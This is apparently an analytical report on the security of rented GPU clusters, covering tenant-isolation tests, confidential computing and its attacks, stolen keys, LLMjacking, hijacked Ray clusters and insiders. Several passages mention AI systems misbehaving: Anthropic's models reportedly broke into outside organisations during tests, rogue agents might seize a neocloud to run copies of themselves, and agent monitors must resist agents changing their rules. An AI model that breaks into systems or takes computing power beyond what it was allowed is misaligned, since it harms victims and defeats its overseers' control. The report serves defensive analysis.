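The security company Lava scanned GPU servers from the outside, whereas ClusterMAX's testers examined clusters from the inside. Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* reported in October that Lava had found more than 2,000 GPU servers on which an NVIDIA monitoring tool, DCGM Exporter, was open to the internet without a login. The servers belonged to about 300 organisations, nearly half of them in the United States.

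Anyone who connected to the tool could see which GPUs an organisation had and how heavily it was using them. The tool also had a flaw that let a stranger overload it. An overload could crash the monitoring, leaving operators unable to see the state of their GPUs, and possibly slow other work on the server. NVIDIA confirmed the flaw, which has a severity score of 8.2 out of 10, and released a fix.

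The fix corrects the flaw but does not restrict who can reach the monitoring tool, which should be accessible only from an internal network or at least require a login. As far as Lava reported, the flaw did not give anyone administrator access or a way to start jobs.

Lava estimated that the exposed GPUs were worth about $100 million, or roughly $50,000 per server. In 2024, Patel and Nishball put the cost of an eight-GPU server at more than $250,000, so many of the exposed machines were probably much smaller than the servers in a frontier training cluster. Some contained consumer graphics cards.

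It is also unclear who was at fault. Lava's co-founder Yakir Kadkoda blamed both providers, for adding capacity faster than they can secure it, and customers, for often not knowing what they are exposing. The customer may well have installed the tool, particularly on bare metal.

### What one large customer concluded

In November, Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data and AI company Databricks, said he had found only one neocloud whose separation between customers seemed strong enough to consider for Databricks' own customers, according to Asianet Newsable. He wrote on X that he had spoken to "top" neoclouds that did not understand the basic mechanisms of tenant isolation or the physical security of data centres.

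Wendell's account is useful because Databricks had a practical reason to find a good provider and, unlike Lava, was not selling security services. It supports the impression from the ClusterMAX tests that the problem isn't limited to very small companies. But it is a short social media post, and he did not name the companies, say how many he had assessed or publish his criteria.

In the same month, Nebius, a large neocloud, told its shareholders that Databricks had chosen it after a "rigorous evaluation". Wendell did not say that the one acceptable provider was Nebius. Nebius referred to AI research and development, whereas Wendell was discussing customers' workloads, for which Databricks may have stricter requirements.

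In September Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, wrote that neoclouds had limited cybersecurity and that rogue AI agents might try to take one over to run more copies of themselves. His comment is better known but should carry less weight as evidence, because SemiAnalysis presents it as a response to its own article, so it is probably not an independent finding.

### Providers' replies and certificates

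Some of the providers had reasonable answers. The one that had set no management key said that it had rushed to hand over the cluster before finishing the final preparation for customers, and had left out the key as a result. If so, its paying customers may have had better protection, but a provider rushing to deliver a cluster to a paying customer could make the same mistake.

Another provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or soften a sentence about visible endpoints in an earlier edition, arguing that it could harm the brand and that engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis kept the finding and corrected the date of the test from December to November. This appears to be the same case as the 532 endpoints. If so, the provider had repaired the fault well before the August article.

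SemiAnalysis gave all the providers 90 days to make repairs, and all of them met the deadline. In some cases it accepted a provider's written statement that a problem was fixed instead of checking the fix itself. When a provider responded slowly or with hostility, SemiAnalysis told that provider's customers and investors, pressure that an ordinary customer could hardly apply.

The larger neoclouds also describe their own security measures. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS, IREN, CRWV At Risk* noted that Nebius had added security controls and was working with CrowdStrike, while CoreWeave listed access management, encryption and container security among its protections. In October CoreWeave announced a framework in which customers approve its engineers' access for a particular task, and that access ends when the task does. This would clarify the rules on staff access, which its earlier documents left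 vague. Other parts of the framework, such as protection for data in use, were still plans, and the announcement is a press release rather than a test result.

Many providers cite security certificates, most commonly SOC 2 and ISO 27001. SOC 2 is an auditor's report on a company's controls, and ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A SOC 2 Type I report covers the design of the controls at one moment, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over several months.

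These certificates do exclude some weak companies. Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis* (April 2025) listed the lack of even basic certificates among the failings of the lowest-rated providers. An auditor can also check whether a company removes former employees' access or reviews its logs, which is difficult to test from outside.

But an audit of this kind usually checks whether a company follows its own procedures, and may never examine an InfiniBand partition. For example, the Bronze provider that failed four version checks presumably had a basic certificate, because SemiAnalysis's published definitions place any provider without one below Bronze.

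A customer could ask for results on specific safeguards instead. vCluster's *ClusterMAX™ Criteria Guide* lists among its requirements partition keys for each tenant, management keys, protection against known container escapes and automatic updates of NVIDIA's container software. A provider can demonstrate most of these on the customer's own cluster before the customer signs a long contract.

### How far the results can be generalised

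The article's numbers don't fully support its title, *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*. Nanos and colleagues describe individual cases or refer to "multiple providers", but do not give the share of the 25 that had each fault. The tests are good evidence that companies with paying customers make serious and basic mistakes, but they can't be used to estimate how common those mistakes are.

The providers chose and supplied the clusters, which could bias the results either way. Companies usually fix problems before an inspection they expect. In the 2025 round, SemiAnalysis sent out its criteria in advance, and some providers fixed critical flaws they had just learned about from that message. Customers whose clusters were not inspected may have had older software for longer. But a test cluster set up in a hurry may have faults that the provider would correct before a normal sale.

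SemiAnalysis does not name the providers behind the serious cases. This protects their customers during repairs, but it also prevents anyone from checking the claims or avoiding those providers. A provider can be open about a flaw after repairing it, as Cloudflare (2026) was in September when it disclosed that outside researchers had found a flaw in its container service that could expose data left on disks by earlier workloads.

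The results are also weak evidence on whether hyperscalers are safer. Azure is the only hyperscaler with its own test results in the August article, and they concern software versions, not attempts to cross from one tenant to another. There is some reason to expect hyperscalers to do better, because Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all publish rules for outsiders who look for flaws in their clouds. According to Nanos and colleagues, Microsoft and Google pay six-figure sums for reports of the most serious flaws, while Amazon and Oracle are less generous. Together AI was the only neocloud that SemiAnalysis knew to pay for such reports.

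SemiAnalysis has commercial interests too. It sells research on the same companies and licenses its ratings for commercial use. *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) states that payments from clients do not depend on the ratings. Even so, SemiAnalysis has an incentive to exaggerate, because alarming findings attract subscribers, and to be lenient, because it needs providers to keep lending it clusters.

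Other companies also benefit from the system. vCluster, for example, promotes its product by pointing out that the security criteria ask for "vCluster or similar" separation. The worst case in the tests came from a provider that had adopted this kind of product but configured it badly, so using a product named in the criteria is a weak guarantee of security.

Some of these faults matter more than others to frontier AI developers. A developer that rents a whole cluster on bare metal may not share its servers or internal network with other customers, and it can probably negotiate better settings than a tester renting four machines. But it may still share a monitoring system or management network with other customers, and a permanent key that gives the provider root access to every node would be just as dangerous on a dedicated cluster.

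The full ratings in *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) appeared on 23 September. They cover 77 providers, of which only 19 received a medal. SemiAnalysis had reported extensive tests of 25 providers in August, so many of the 77 ratings probably rely on lighter checks and interviews.

CoreWeave and Nebius share the highest tier, Platinum. Google Cloud rose to Gold, while Azure fell to Silver and Crusoe to Bronze. Security is only one of the ten categories rated, alongside others such as price, storage and customer support, so the tiers are not security grades. CoreWeave announced its Platinum rating on the same day and presented it as recognition of its performance, reliability and scalability.

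## Confidential computing and the laboratory attacks on it

Encrypting disks and network traffic doesn't protect a model's weights while the model runs, because a program must decrypt its data to use it. On an ordinary rented server, anyone who administers the hypervisor or the host operating system can therefore copy the weights from memory. Confidential computing uses hardware to prevent this. The processor encrypts a running workload's memory with keys that the machine's operator never has. It also gives the tenant signed proof, called attestation, of which firmware and software the machine is running.

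Confidential computing appeals to AI developers because they would no longer need to trust the provider's administrators with their weights. It would matter much less how many engineers had root on the host, whether they shared a permanent key, or what the contract promised about staff access. Amazon's Nitro System has a similar aim but still relies on Amazon's release process. Attestation lets a customer check a particular machine before sending it anything secret, though the customer still has to trust the chipmakers.

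### From a protected virtual machine to the decryption key

Suppose a developer wants to run its model on a neocloud's GPU server. It uploads encrypted weights and keeps the key on a separate system called a key broker.

The provider starts a confidential virtual machine on a processor with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP technology. Each virtual machine has its own temporary encryption key. The provider's hypervisor can still start and stop the virtual machine, but it can read its memory only in encrypted form. NVIDIA's GPU protection cannot work without this step, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of the design by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University. The virtual machine holds the weights before the GPU does and has full rights to configure the GPU, so an intruder who gets into the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection.

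Next, the GPU starts in confidential mode. Small processors inside it check NVIDIA's signatures on the firmware, and a firewall closes most of the routes the host normally uses to reach the GPU's memory and settings. When Gu and colleagues scanned the control registers of an H100 in this mode, 99.78% of the fields returned zero. Another 1,042 fields (0.02%) returned other values, and the researchers called on NVIDIA to explain what these fields do.

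NVIDIA's driver in the virtual machine and the GPU then agree on a shared secret. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from it, each for a different kind of traffic. The link between processor and GPU passes through hardware that the tenant doesn't trust, so data crosses it encrypted. The GPU decrypts the data in a protected region of its own memory. The weights have to be in plain text for the GPU to use them, so the firewall and the chip's packaging protect them there.

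NVIDIA builds a key into each GPU during manufacture. The GPU uses this key to certify a second key, which signs the attestation report. The report contains 64 measurements, which are cryptographic fingerprints of the firmware and settings. A verifier checks the signature and a chain of five certificates leading back to NVIDIA, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them, and compares the measurements with a list of approved values. The processor produces its own signed report about the virtual machine.

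The broker releases the decryption key only if the reports match what the developer approved. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* explains that this check normally happens once, at startup, so it does not delay each request to the model. A matching report is therefore stronger evidence of how the machine started than of what somebody did inside it a week later.

If the provider runs the broker and writes its rules, the provider's administrators may be able to approve a machine that the developer would have rejected. CoreWeave's October framework lets customers keep using their own key systems, and CoreWeave says such a system can require valid attestation before it decrypts data.

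OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, recently proposed a standard for the exchange. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), the developer signs a list of conditions, and the broker sends a single-use challenge so that nobody can present an old report as a new one. The developer can withdraw access if the conditions change. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100 and, separately, on AMD and Intel servers. The public test suite has 91 checks, but they use artificial evidence and skip the GPU's cryptographic verification, so passing them does not show that any real machine is secure.

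### One GPU, eight GPUs and a whole cluster

Confidential computing gives the most complete protection on a single GPU, but a frontier model needs many. The table below shows what the protection covers at each scale.

| Scale | What it protects | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU (H100 or later) | Virtual machine, link to the GPU, GPU memory | Some control information remains visible to the host |
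| Eight Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, in one server | The same, with all eight in one virtual machine | Traffic between the GPUs is unencrypted |
| Eight Blackwell GPUs (B200 or B300) in one server | The same, plus traffic between the GPUs | Slower training |
| 72 Rubin GPUs in one rack | All GPUs, processors and links in the rack, according to NVIDIA | The evidence is mainly NVIDIA's own description |
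| Many servers or racks | Each one separately | Software has to protect the traffic between them, at an unknown cost |

Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA left the links between GPUs unencrypted for speed on the older Hopper servers. Anyone who tapped those links might therefore see the intermediate results that the GPUs exchange. Blackwell encrypts the links within a server.

The gap between servers matters most for training, which may use thousands of them. In an ordinary cluster, a network card reads a GPU's memory directly. Asad and Grunseid explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) that confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through the processor on each side, along a slower encrypted route. They did not measure how much this slows a multi-server job. A newer standard would let the GPU and network card exchange data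 directly within the protected area, but the system they tested did not support it.

A cluster also needs a way to decide which servers may join. *C8s* (2026) proposes a design for Kubernetes in which each server combines the evidence from its processor and GPUs in one report, and a central service verifies it. The servers then communicate over connections tied to that attestation. This extends the trusted area across the cluster but makes the central service a valuable target, because whoever controls its rules can admit a server.

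Cloud companies were only beginning to offer all this in 2026. In March the small cloud company Corvex (2026) announced that it had a production system on B200 servers with encrypted links between the GPUs. In April Google previewed confidential virtual machines with RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, and a version of its Gemini models that runs in protected form on customers' own Blackwell hardware, according to IT-Online's *Nvidia, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026). The RTX PRO 6000 is a smaller GPU than those in frontier training clusters.

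CoreWeave "intends" to offer confidential computing on Rubin servers with eight GPUs, which it expects in the last quarter of 2026. It plans to start with selected bare metal customers. On bare metal, the provider retains power mostly through the BMC, the DPU and physical access. NVIDIA now advertises a "Confidential Bare-Metal" product that it says lets AI labs verify the machines themselves and keeps the provider "outside the trusted boundary". A customer would want to know exactly which of the provider's powers the product removes.

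NVIDIA's Ian Buck has said that Amazon and Google Cloud are using Vera Rubin systems in production, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC*. He did not say whether they had switched on confidential mode. NVIDIA also lists SpaceXAI as using confidential computing to protect its model weights on Dell servers at customers' own sites. None of these announcements describes a developer training a frontier model in confidential mode.

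### The cost in speed

Asad and Grunseid ran the same work with and without protection on one server with eight B200 GPUs.

| Workload | Loss of speed in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| Running a model on one GPU, adapted software | Under 1% |
| Running a model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Running a model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| The same, with short answers | About 14% |
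| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 10–13% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | 24% |

The training figures give the extra time per step, and the others give lost output per second.

One of the two main drawbacks of confidential computing is that every command the processor sends to a GPU takes a little over 12 microseconds longer. In one test, a model took 4.51 milliseconds per step of generating text without confidential computing, and the software sent about 185 commands per step. The delays added about 2.3 milliseconds to each step, or roughly 50%. Software that bundles the commands together avoids most of this delay.

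The second drawback is harder to avoid. Encryption slowed the links between GPUs by about 11–18%, and training uses these links heavily. Encryption had almost no effect on the calculations inside each GPU.

NVIDIA's results are similar. It advertises "up to" 98% of normal performance, while its table for a large model on B300 GPUs shows output losses of 1.0% to 7.5%. Both sources have reasons to want the loss to look small, since NVIDIA sells the chips and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, but both also published their less flattering numbers. A developer with valuable weights would probably accept a loss this small when running a finished model. A loss of 10% or more is much harder to accept in a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and these tests don't show what the loss would be across hundreds of servers.

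Confidential mode also disables the usual tools for examining how a program performs on the GPU, because they could leak protected data. This would make it harder for engineers to find out why a training run is slow.

### What independent researchers could inspect

The speed tests did not check the security. Gu and colleagues tried to, but NVIDIA publishes few details and keeps much of the software closed. They had a server with eight H100s but could use only one at a time in confidential mode. They modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers to record the traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU, and examined the shared memory as a hostile operator would see it.

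The researchers identified six routes for data and found weaknesses of varying seriousness in five. On the route for management commands, for example, NVIDIA encrypted the contents but left the labels readable. An operator could see what kind of activity was taking place, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands. The duration of some transfers revealed whether they were large or small. The signals that confirm the GPU has wiped its memory had no protection against tampering.

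None of this let the researchers read a model's weights. But they could not properly inspect the sixth route, which carries the weights, the training data and the programs. That route belongs to CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on GPUs. CUDA's main components are closed source, as is the GPU's firmware. The researchers could see CUDA obtaining encryption keys, but could only offer "reasoned speculation" about how it used them.

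So the study is fairly reassuring about the overall design but does not confirm the most important part. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA's security team, but their paper does not include a response. Newer drivers have separate keys for wiping memory, so NVIDIA has changed at least some of the design since the early versions. The results apply to only one GPU model, and Blackwell and Rubin may have different weaknesses.

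### Attacks by somebody who can touch the server

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published *TEE.fail*, an attack on the processor side of the system. SecurityWeek reported that the attacker needs physical access to the server to place a device between the processor and its memory. The device cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025), while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

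The researchers extracted cryptographic keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. In some cases these included the secret keys that sign attestation reports, even on fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. With such a key they could get around NVIDIA's protection and run AI workloads without it. That protection relies on the processor's part of the attestation evidence, so they did not have to break into the GPU.

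This undermines the final step above for a developer, because a broker that received a false report with a genuine signature could send the key to a machine whose operator can read everything. Help Net Security makes the same point about OPAQUE's standard, since nobody can tell from a valid signature whether the signing key has been stolen.

SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue a fix for *TEE.fail*. The weakness is in how their chips encrypt memory, so customers probably have to wait for new hardware or rely on guards and locks. Two other attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared weeks earlier, which suggests that *TEE.fail* was not an isolated result.

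Researchers have also found flaws that need no physical access. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists CacheWarp in 2023 as the first software-only attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against tampering. Gu and colleagues cite further work on AMD's and Intel's technologies, including an attack on TDX published in 2026. These flaws are more worrying in one respect, because an operator's remote administrators could use them. But chip makers can often repair them with updates, and a broker can refuse a machine with old firmware.

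Physical attacks are harder in a guarded hall than in a laboratory, because the attacker would have to open a server and install a device unnoticed. However, the landlord's and provider's technicians are best placed to do this, and confidential computing was meant to remove the need to trust them. They might not even need to touch the developer's own servers. If the broker accepts any genuine processor, a key taken from one machine might be used to impersonate another elsewhere.

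A developer can reduce this risk by accepting only listed machines in buildings it has inspected, and by revoking a machine's approval if it goes missing or somebody opens it unexpectedly. Confidential computing then adds to physical security, but it is a poor substitute for it, especially against a state that could recruit a technician.

### Weights, tampering and unapproved jobs

Confidential computing protects weights against theft as its supporters claim, with the exceptions above. It would greatly reduce what the provider's remote administrators can read. If all three clusters in the earlier invented example used it correctly, most of the 65 outsiders would no longer have any practical way to copy the model from memory.

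The benefit against tampering is smaller. The hardware can detect changes to protected memory, and attestation can reveal that somebody replaced the software before launch. But training data and checkpoints are in storage much of the time, outside the protected area, so the developer has to encrypt and sign them separately. If one of the developer's own employees adds harmful code to an approved program, the attestation report will still match.

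Confidential computing does least to limit the operator's control of the machines themselves. An operator can switch a server off at any time, and Gu and colleagues note that the design does not try to prevent this. The operator could also end the developer's job and restart the GPUs in ordinary mode, which would give it the computing power for its own work but not the developer's model.

On the managed cluster in the example, the provider's 25 control plane engineers could still submit a job. A properly configured broker should withhold the model's key from that job unless the job ran approved software, so the engineers could waste GPU time but would have difficulty using the developer's model. The developer's 450 researchers and 20 administrators, and the three AI agents with administrator accounts, would keep their existing rights.

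Attestation confirms which software started, but not whether an agent running inside the protected environment is using its permissions appropriately. If the agent is allowed to read the decrypted weights or submit jobs, the hardware hides that activity from the provider as it would any other. This also makes it harder for a provider to check what its customers are running.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists several things that its protected containers do not cover, including flaws in applications, attacks on availability, and the security of outside networks and storage. In September NVIDIA announced separate products for agents, including OpenShell and Sentry. NVIDIA says that OpenShell limits what an agent can do, and that Sentry monitors the agent from the DPU and can isolate it within milliseconds. A developer would still have to decide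 which actions to forbid and make sure that the agent could not change those rules.

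## Stolen credentials, insiders and hijacked GPUs

Researchers carried out the attacks on confidential computing in laboratories, where they could open their own servers. In the disclosed breaches below, intruders mostly used simpler means, such as a valid key, a staff job or a management page that required no password.

### Keys stolen from AI developer platforms

Brev is an NVIDIA service through which developers rent GPU machines. NVIDIA told customers about unauthorised activity on the service from 4 to 20 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys*. The intruder may have obtained SSH keys, files that let their holder log in to a remote machine without a password. NVIDIA replaced the keys and said it had found no evidence of misuse. It has not said how the intruder got in or whether anyone reached customers' data or jobs. Depending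 on a machine's other protections, someone with its key could have taken control of it and run jobs on the customer's rented GPUs.

Many similar companies had breaches that month. On 30 October, Read and McCarthy (2026), of the Google-owned security company Wiz, listed nine in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*. The platforms help programmers build, host or run AI applications, and only some of them rent out GPUs. By 7 November the count had reached at least 14, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), which also mentioned unconfirmed reports of an attack on RunPod, a GPU cloud.

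The intruders mainly looked for environment variables, the settings where these platforms store customers' passwords and keys. The table below shows four of the cases.

| Platform | Date on Wiz's list | Stated cause | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeabur | 14 October | Stolen credentials | The company is closing down |
| OpenCode | 16–17 October | A "legacy system" | Users reported unauthorised charges |
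| Railway | 20 October | Somebody gained extra rights in the systems that build customers' software | Unverified report of $371,000 in stolen cryptocurrency |
| Northflank | 30 October | Not stated | After a warning from Wiz, it told customers to replace every stored key |

Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, came closest to a theft of model weights. It detected a breach on 6 October and at first said that someone had used internal credentials to reach the settings of some customers' evaluation jobs, but that it had found no evidence of access to models or training data. A later investigation found that the intruders had in some cases reached datasets and unfinished models, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg.

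On 24 October somebody broke into the cloud company that hosts Fireworks' servers and obtained tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Fireworks' customers, such as the software companies Cursor and Notion, therefore depended on the security of a company they may have had no contract with.

*Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes another intruder, who started with the stolen service account of a single application and gained cluster-admin rights, which give full control of a Kubernetes cluster. The intrusion was part of a campaign that Wiz connected, with varying confidence, to activity at more than a dozen organisations between late October and mid-November.

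Several safeguards had failed there. The application's account could start containers with full access to the underlying server, and no admission control blocked them. The server also held the credentials of other programs, one of which could read secrets that led to control of the whole cluster. Wiz's monitoring detected the activity, which was easy to recognise because the attack software labelled much of its work "pentest", short for penetration test. The intruder stole code and passwords. Cluster-admin rights would also have let the intruder run unapproved jobs, but McCarthy and Ramati do not report any.

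### What thieves do with access to models

Someone who steals a key to an AI model can send it requests, which run on somebody else's GPUs while the key's owner pays. Security companies call this LLMjacking. The thief doesn't need administrator access or a place in the scheduler's queue, because the requests look to the provider like a paying customer's.

Wiz tracked two companies' keys after a breach at one of the October platforms. Within 30 minutes of the theft, somebody tested both with a single request each, then sent a few dozen requests a day to check that they still worked. After four days, the first key was used for about 800,000 requests in 30 hours, until its owner dealt with the problem. Roughly 90% of those requests succeeded. The second key had tighter restrictions, but after a week one address used it for about 1.7 million requests in 13 hours, and more than a million succeeded.

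An owner who replaced the first key within those four days would have lost almost nothing. But the owner could hardly have known to replace it until the platform reported the breach or somebody noticed the small test requests.

Charges on the two keys totalled more than $100,000 at list prices, or roughly six cents per successful request. In a case Google's researchers described, a thief made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in costs, or almost $2 per request. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reported this and other cases from the financial, retail, technology and transport sectors. Individual users lose less, but those affected by the OpenCode breach reported charges from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials,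 triggers unauthorized charges* (2026).

The thieves often sell the access. One service, Jet Night, charged about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it said were the most advanced models, when a comparable legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250. Google's researchers concluded that the service could profit only by using stolen keys. Google expects criminals to favour this trade over cryptocurrency mining, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*.

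Attackers still install cryptocurrency miners, and some use hijacked AI models to do it. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI model. An attack tool sent the decoy its full instructions, which were to find new victims and install miners on their machines, taking up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

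The decoy logged more than 127,000 requests from outside. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports that decoys run by Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. These numbers measure how often attackers look for open models, which is only loosely related to how often they find one.

### Management software open to the internet

The best-known campaigns to run unauthorised jobs on AI clusters exploited Ray, an open-source program that spreads AI work over many machines. Ray accepted jobs without a login because its developer, Anyscale, expected customers to run it only inside a protected network, but many left it open to the internet.

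In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that intruders had been using such clusters for at least seven months, a campaign it named ShadowRay. The intruders had installed cryptocurrency miners and could also read passwords and tamper with models. Oligo, rather than the victims, revealed the campaign. It estimated that the machines and computing power the intruders could reach were worth almost $1 billion, but that figure is a poor guide to what the victims lost.

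In November 2025, Oligo reported a second campaign. By then it could find more than 230,000 Ray servers on the public internet, up from a few thousand during the first campaign, though some may have had other protection. The intruders kept their mining software's processor use well below the maximum, which made it harder to notice.

Companies still leave management tools exposed. On 26 October 2026, an intruder entered the blockchain company Chainstack through a monitoring dashboard, according to The Block's *Chainstack says AI-powered security breach exposed customer data; threat now contained* (2026). Staff had set up the dashboard for testing and left it on the internet with its default administrator password. The intruder reached production systems three days later and obtained customers' names, email addresses and password hashes (scrambled copies of passwords). Chainstack noticed the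 intrusion on 31 October and closed the routes the intruder had used.

In November, an attacker exploited a flaw in Commander, the bitcoin mining company Luxor's software for managing fleets of machines. The attacker redirected the computing power of more than a dozen customers' accounts, according to The Block's *Luxor hit by AI-enabled attack that redirected client hashrate, says vulnerability patched* (2026). Luxor fixed the flaw within two hours and promised to compensate the customers. These were bitcoin machines rather than GPUs, but GPU providers also manage many customers' servers through central software.

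### Insiders

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 and accused him of maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. It confirmed this publicly only in October, after online rumours that he had disrupted a cluster of 8,000 GPUs and cost the company tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those figures seriously exaggerated and said the incident had not affected its commercial products. It later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

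Chinese media reported that the interference lasted about two months. A failed training run can have many innocent causes, so engineers may take a long time to suspect a colleague, particularly one with a good reason to be working on the code.

The other well-documented insiders wanted money. In 2014 the inspector general of the US National Science Foundation reported that a researcher had used supercomputers at two universities to mine bitcoin. The mining used more than $150,000 of computer time and earned $8,000 to $10,000. In early 2018 a contractor at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, mined about A$9,400 of cryptocurrency on its supercomputers, which cost the agency about A$76,000. A court sentenced him in 2020. Mining was profitable for both men only because someone else paid for the computing, which was worth many times what they earned.

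Security staff caught a third group more quickly. In February 2018 Russian authorities detained engineers at the nuclear research centre in Sarov who had tried to mine cryptocurrency on its supercomputer. The machine was supposed to stay offline, and the attempt to connect it to the internet alerted the centre's security department. A rented GPU cluster normally has many legitimate outside connections, so an unauthorised one would be harder to notice there.

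### The 2020 intrusions at European supercomputers

Many users from different institutions have long shared research supercomputers. In May 2020 several European centres discovered intruders and closed their systems to users. They included the Edinburgh centre that ran the ARCHER supercomputer and centres in Germany and Switzerland.

The intruders had logged in with SSH credentials stolen from users, some of them at universities in Canada, China and Poland. Researchers often have accounts at more than one centre, which helped the intruders move between them. The security team of EGI, a European federation of research computing centres, described two sets of incidents. In one, the intruders mined the cryptocurrency Monero, at some sites only at night. The purpose of the other was unclear.

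ARCHER stayed closed to users for more than a week, and all of them had to replace their passwords and SSH keys. The centres published no total cost, but most of it was probably lost research time and rebuilding systems, which would far exceed the value of the coins. A copied key could be enough to pass as a legitimate user, as it could at Brev six years later.

### Whether AI has made such attacks more common

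SemiAnalysis changed its view on this within three months. In August 2026, Nanos and colleagues expected to find that AI had sharply increased the number of published software flaws, but they mostly found no change. The quarterly counts for NVIDIA's driver, CUDA, Kubernetes, Docker and PyTorch (a common library for building AI models) did not rise as expected. The count for the Linux kernel had no statistically significant trend.

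Nanos and colleagues found two exceptions. Members of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations a powerful model for finding flaws, reported significantly more flaws than a comparison group. Reports of flaws in NVIDIA's and AMD's AI software had also surged. The researchers doubted that either result proved much, because Glasswing members like to advertise their fixes, and AI software was changing quickly and gaining users anyway. They had also run many tests, some of which would look significant by chance. But they noted that overwhelmed reviewers might publish flaws so late that the counts missed a real change.

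On 30 November, Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Cybersecurity Monday* that "we are sleepwalking through the biggest change in the history of cybersecurity". Their subtitle gives rising vulnerability counts as one reason. The US National Vulnerability Database received nearly 17,500 new flaws in October, about four times as many as a year earlier, according to *Patchpocalypse* (International Business Times, 2026). The total for 2026 had already passed 100,000, more than 2024 and 2025 combined.

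These figures make it much harder to argue that AI has had no visible effect on the discovery of flaws. They do not directly contradict the August findings, which mostly concerned a handful of programs over an earlier period. They are weaker evidence about break-ins, since defenders find many flaws before anyone exploits them. A count of software flaws would also miss stolen credentials and default passwords, which enabled several of the October breaches.

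The breaches are better evidence. The November article lists those at Fireworks, Railway, OpenCode and Lightning AI, all after August. McCarthy and Ramati counted twenty more related incidents in the roughly three weeks after Wiz's first list, and requests to Wiz's incident response team tripled. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp, another platform on Wiz's list, reported signs of a "swarm" of AI agents. Chainstack said its intruder had used ARTEX, a free attack tool that uses AI agents for many of the steps.

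The rest of the November list is less relevant. According to Obsolete's *Will AI Break the Internet?*, it includes outages at Microsoft and the National Security Agency and a halt to US flights, but officials or the companies said there was no evidence of an attack. The essay, which argues for a freeze on frontier AI development, also says apparent amateurs have used AI to break into more than 100 companies, for as little as $50 per success.

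AI has probably made these attacks more frequent since the autumn, mainly by letting people with little skill or money try old methods on many targets at once. The size of the increase is much less certain, because nobody has published a consistent count of break-ins at compute providers before and after these AI tools appeared. Wiz also sells protection against such attacks, and its October list may have encouraged other victims to come forward.

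### Cases that never become public

Companies usually decide for themselves how much to disclose, and what they first publish can be wrong, as at Fireworks. They can also disclose an intrusion very late. Trend Micro dates the start of an intrusion at the hosting company Vercel to about June 2024, and Vercel disclosed it in April 2026. Some victims don't know they were attacked. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations during tests from April 2026 onwards, and that the company discovered this only when it audited its tests in July.

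It can also be hard to tell when a breach has ended. Channel 24's *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць* (2026) reports that criminals collected keys from more than 2,500 organisations after an attack on 24 March 2026, and that a researcher found some still worked almost five months later, although the victims had said they had replaced them all. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* describes how thieves stole access tokens in May and apparently different groups used them weeks later.

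Other keys have been public without anyone reporting a theft. Wiz examined 50 leading AI companies and found that 65% had leaked working secrets on GitHub, a code-sharing site, according to ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets*. One company's leaked keys gave access to about a thousand private models. Wiz tried to warn the companies, but half of its warnings got no reply or did not get through.

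The known cases also over-represent attacks that visibly cost the victim money. Mining slows a cluster down and LLMjacking produces a large bill, but somebody who copies model weights with a valid key may leave only an entry in an access log. None of these cases involves the theft of a finished frontier model, but the lack of reports is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened.

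## AI agents that gained privileges or used computing power without permission

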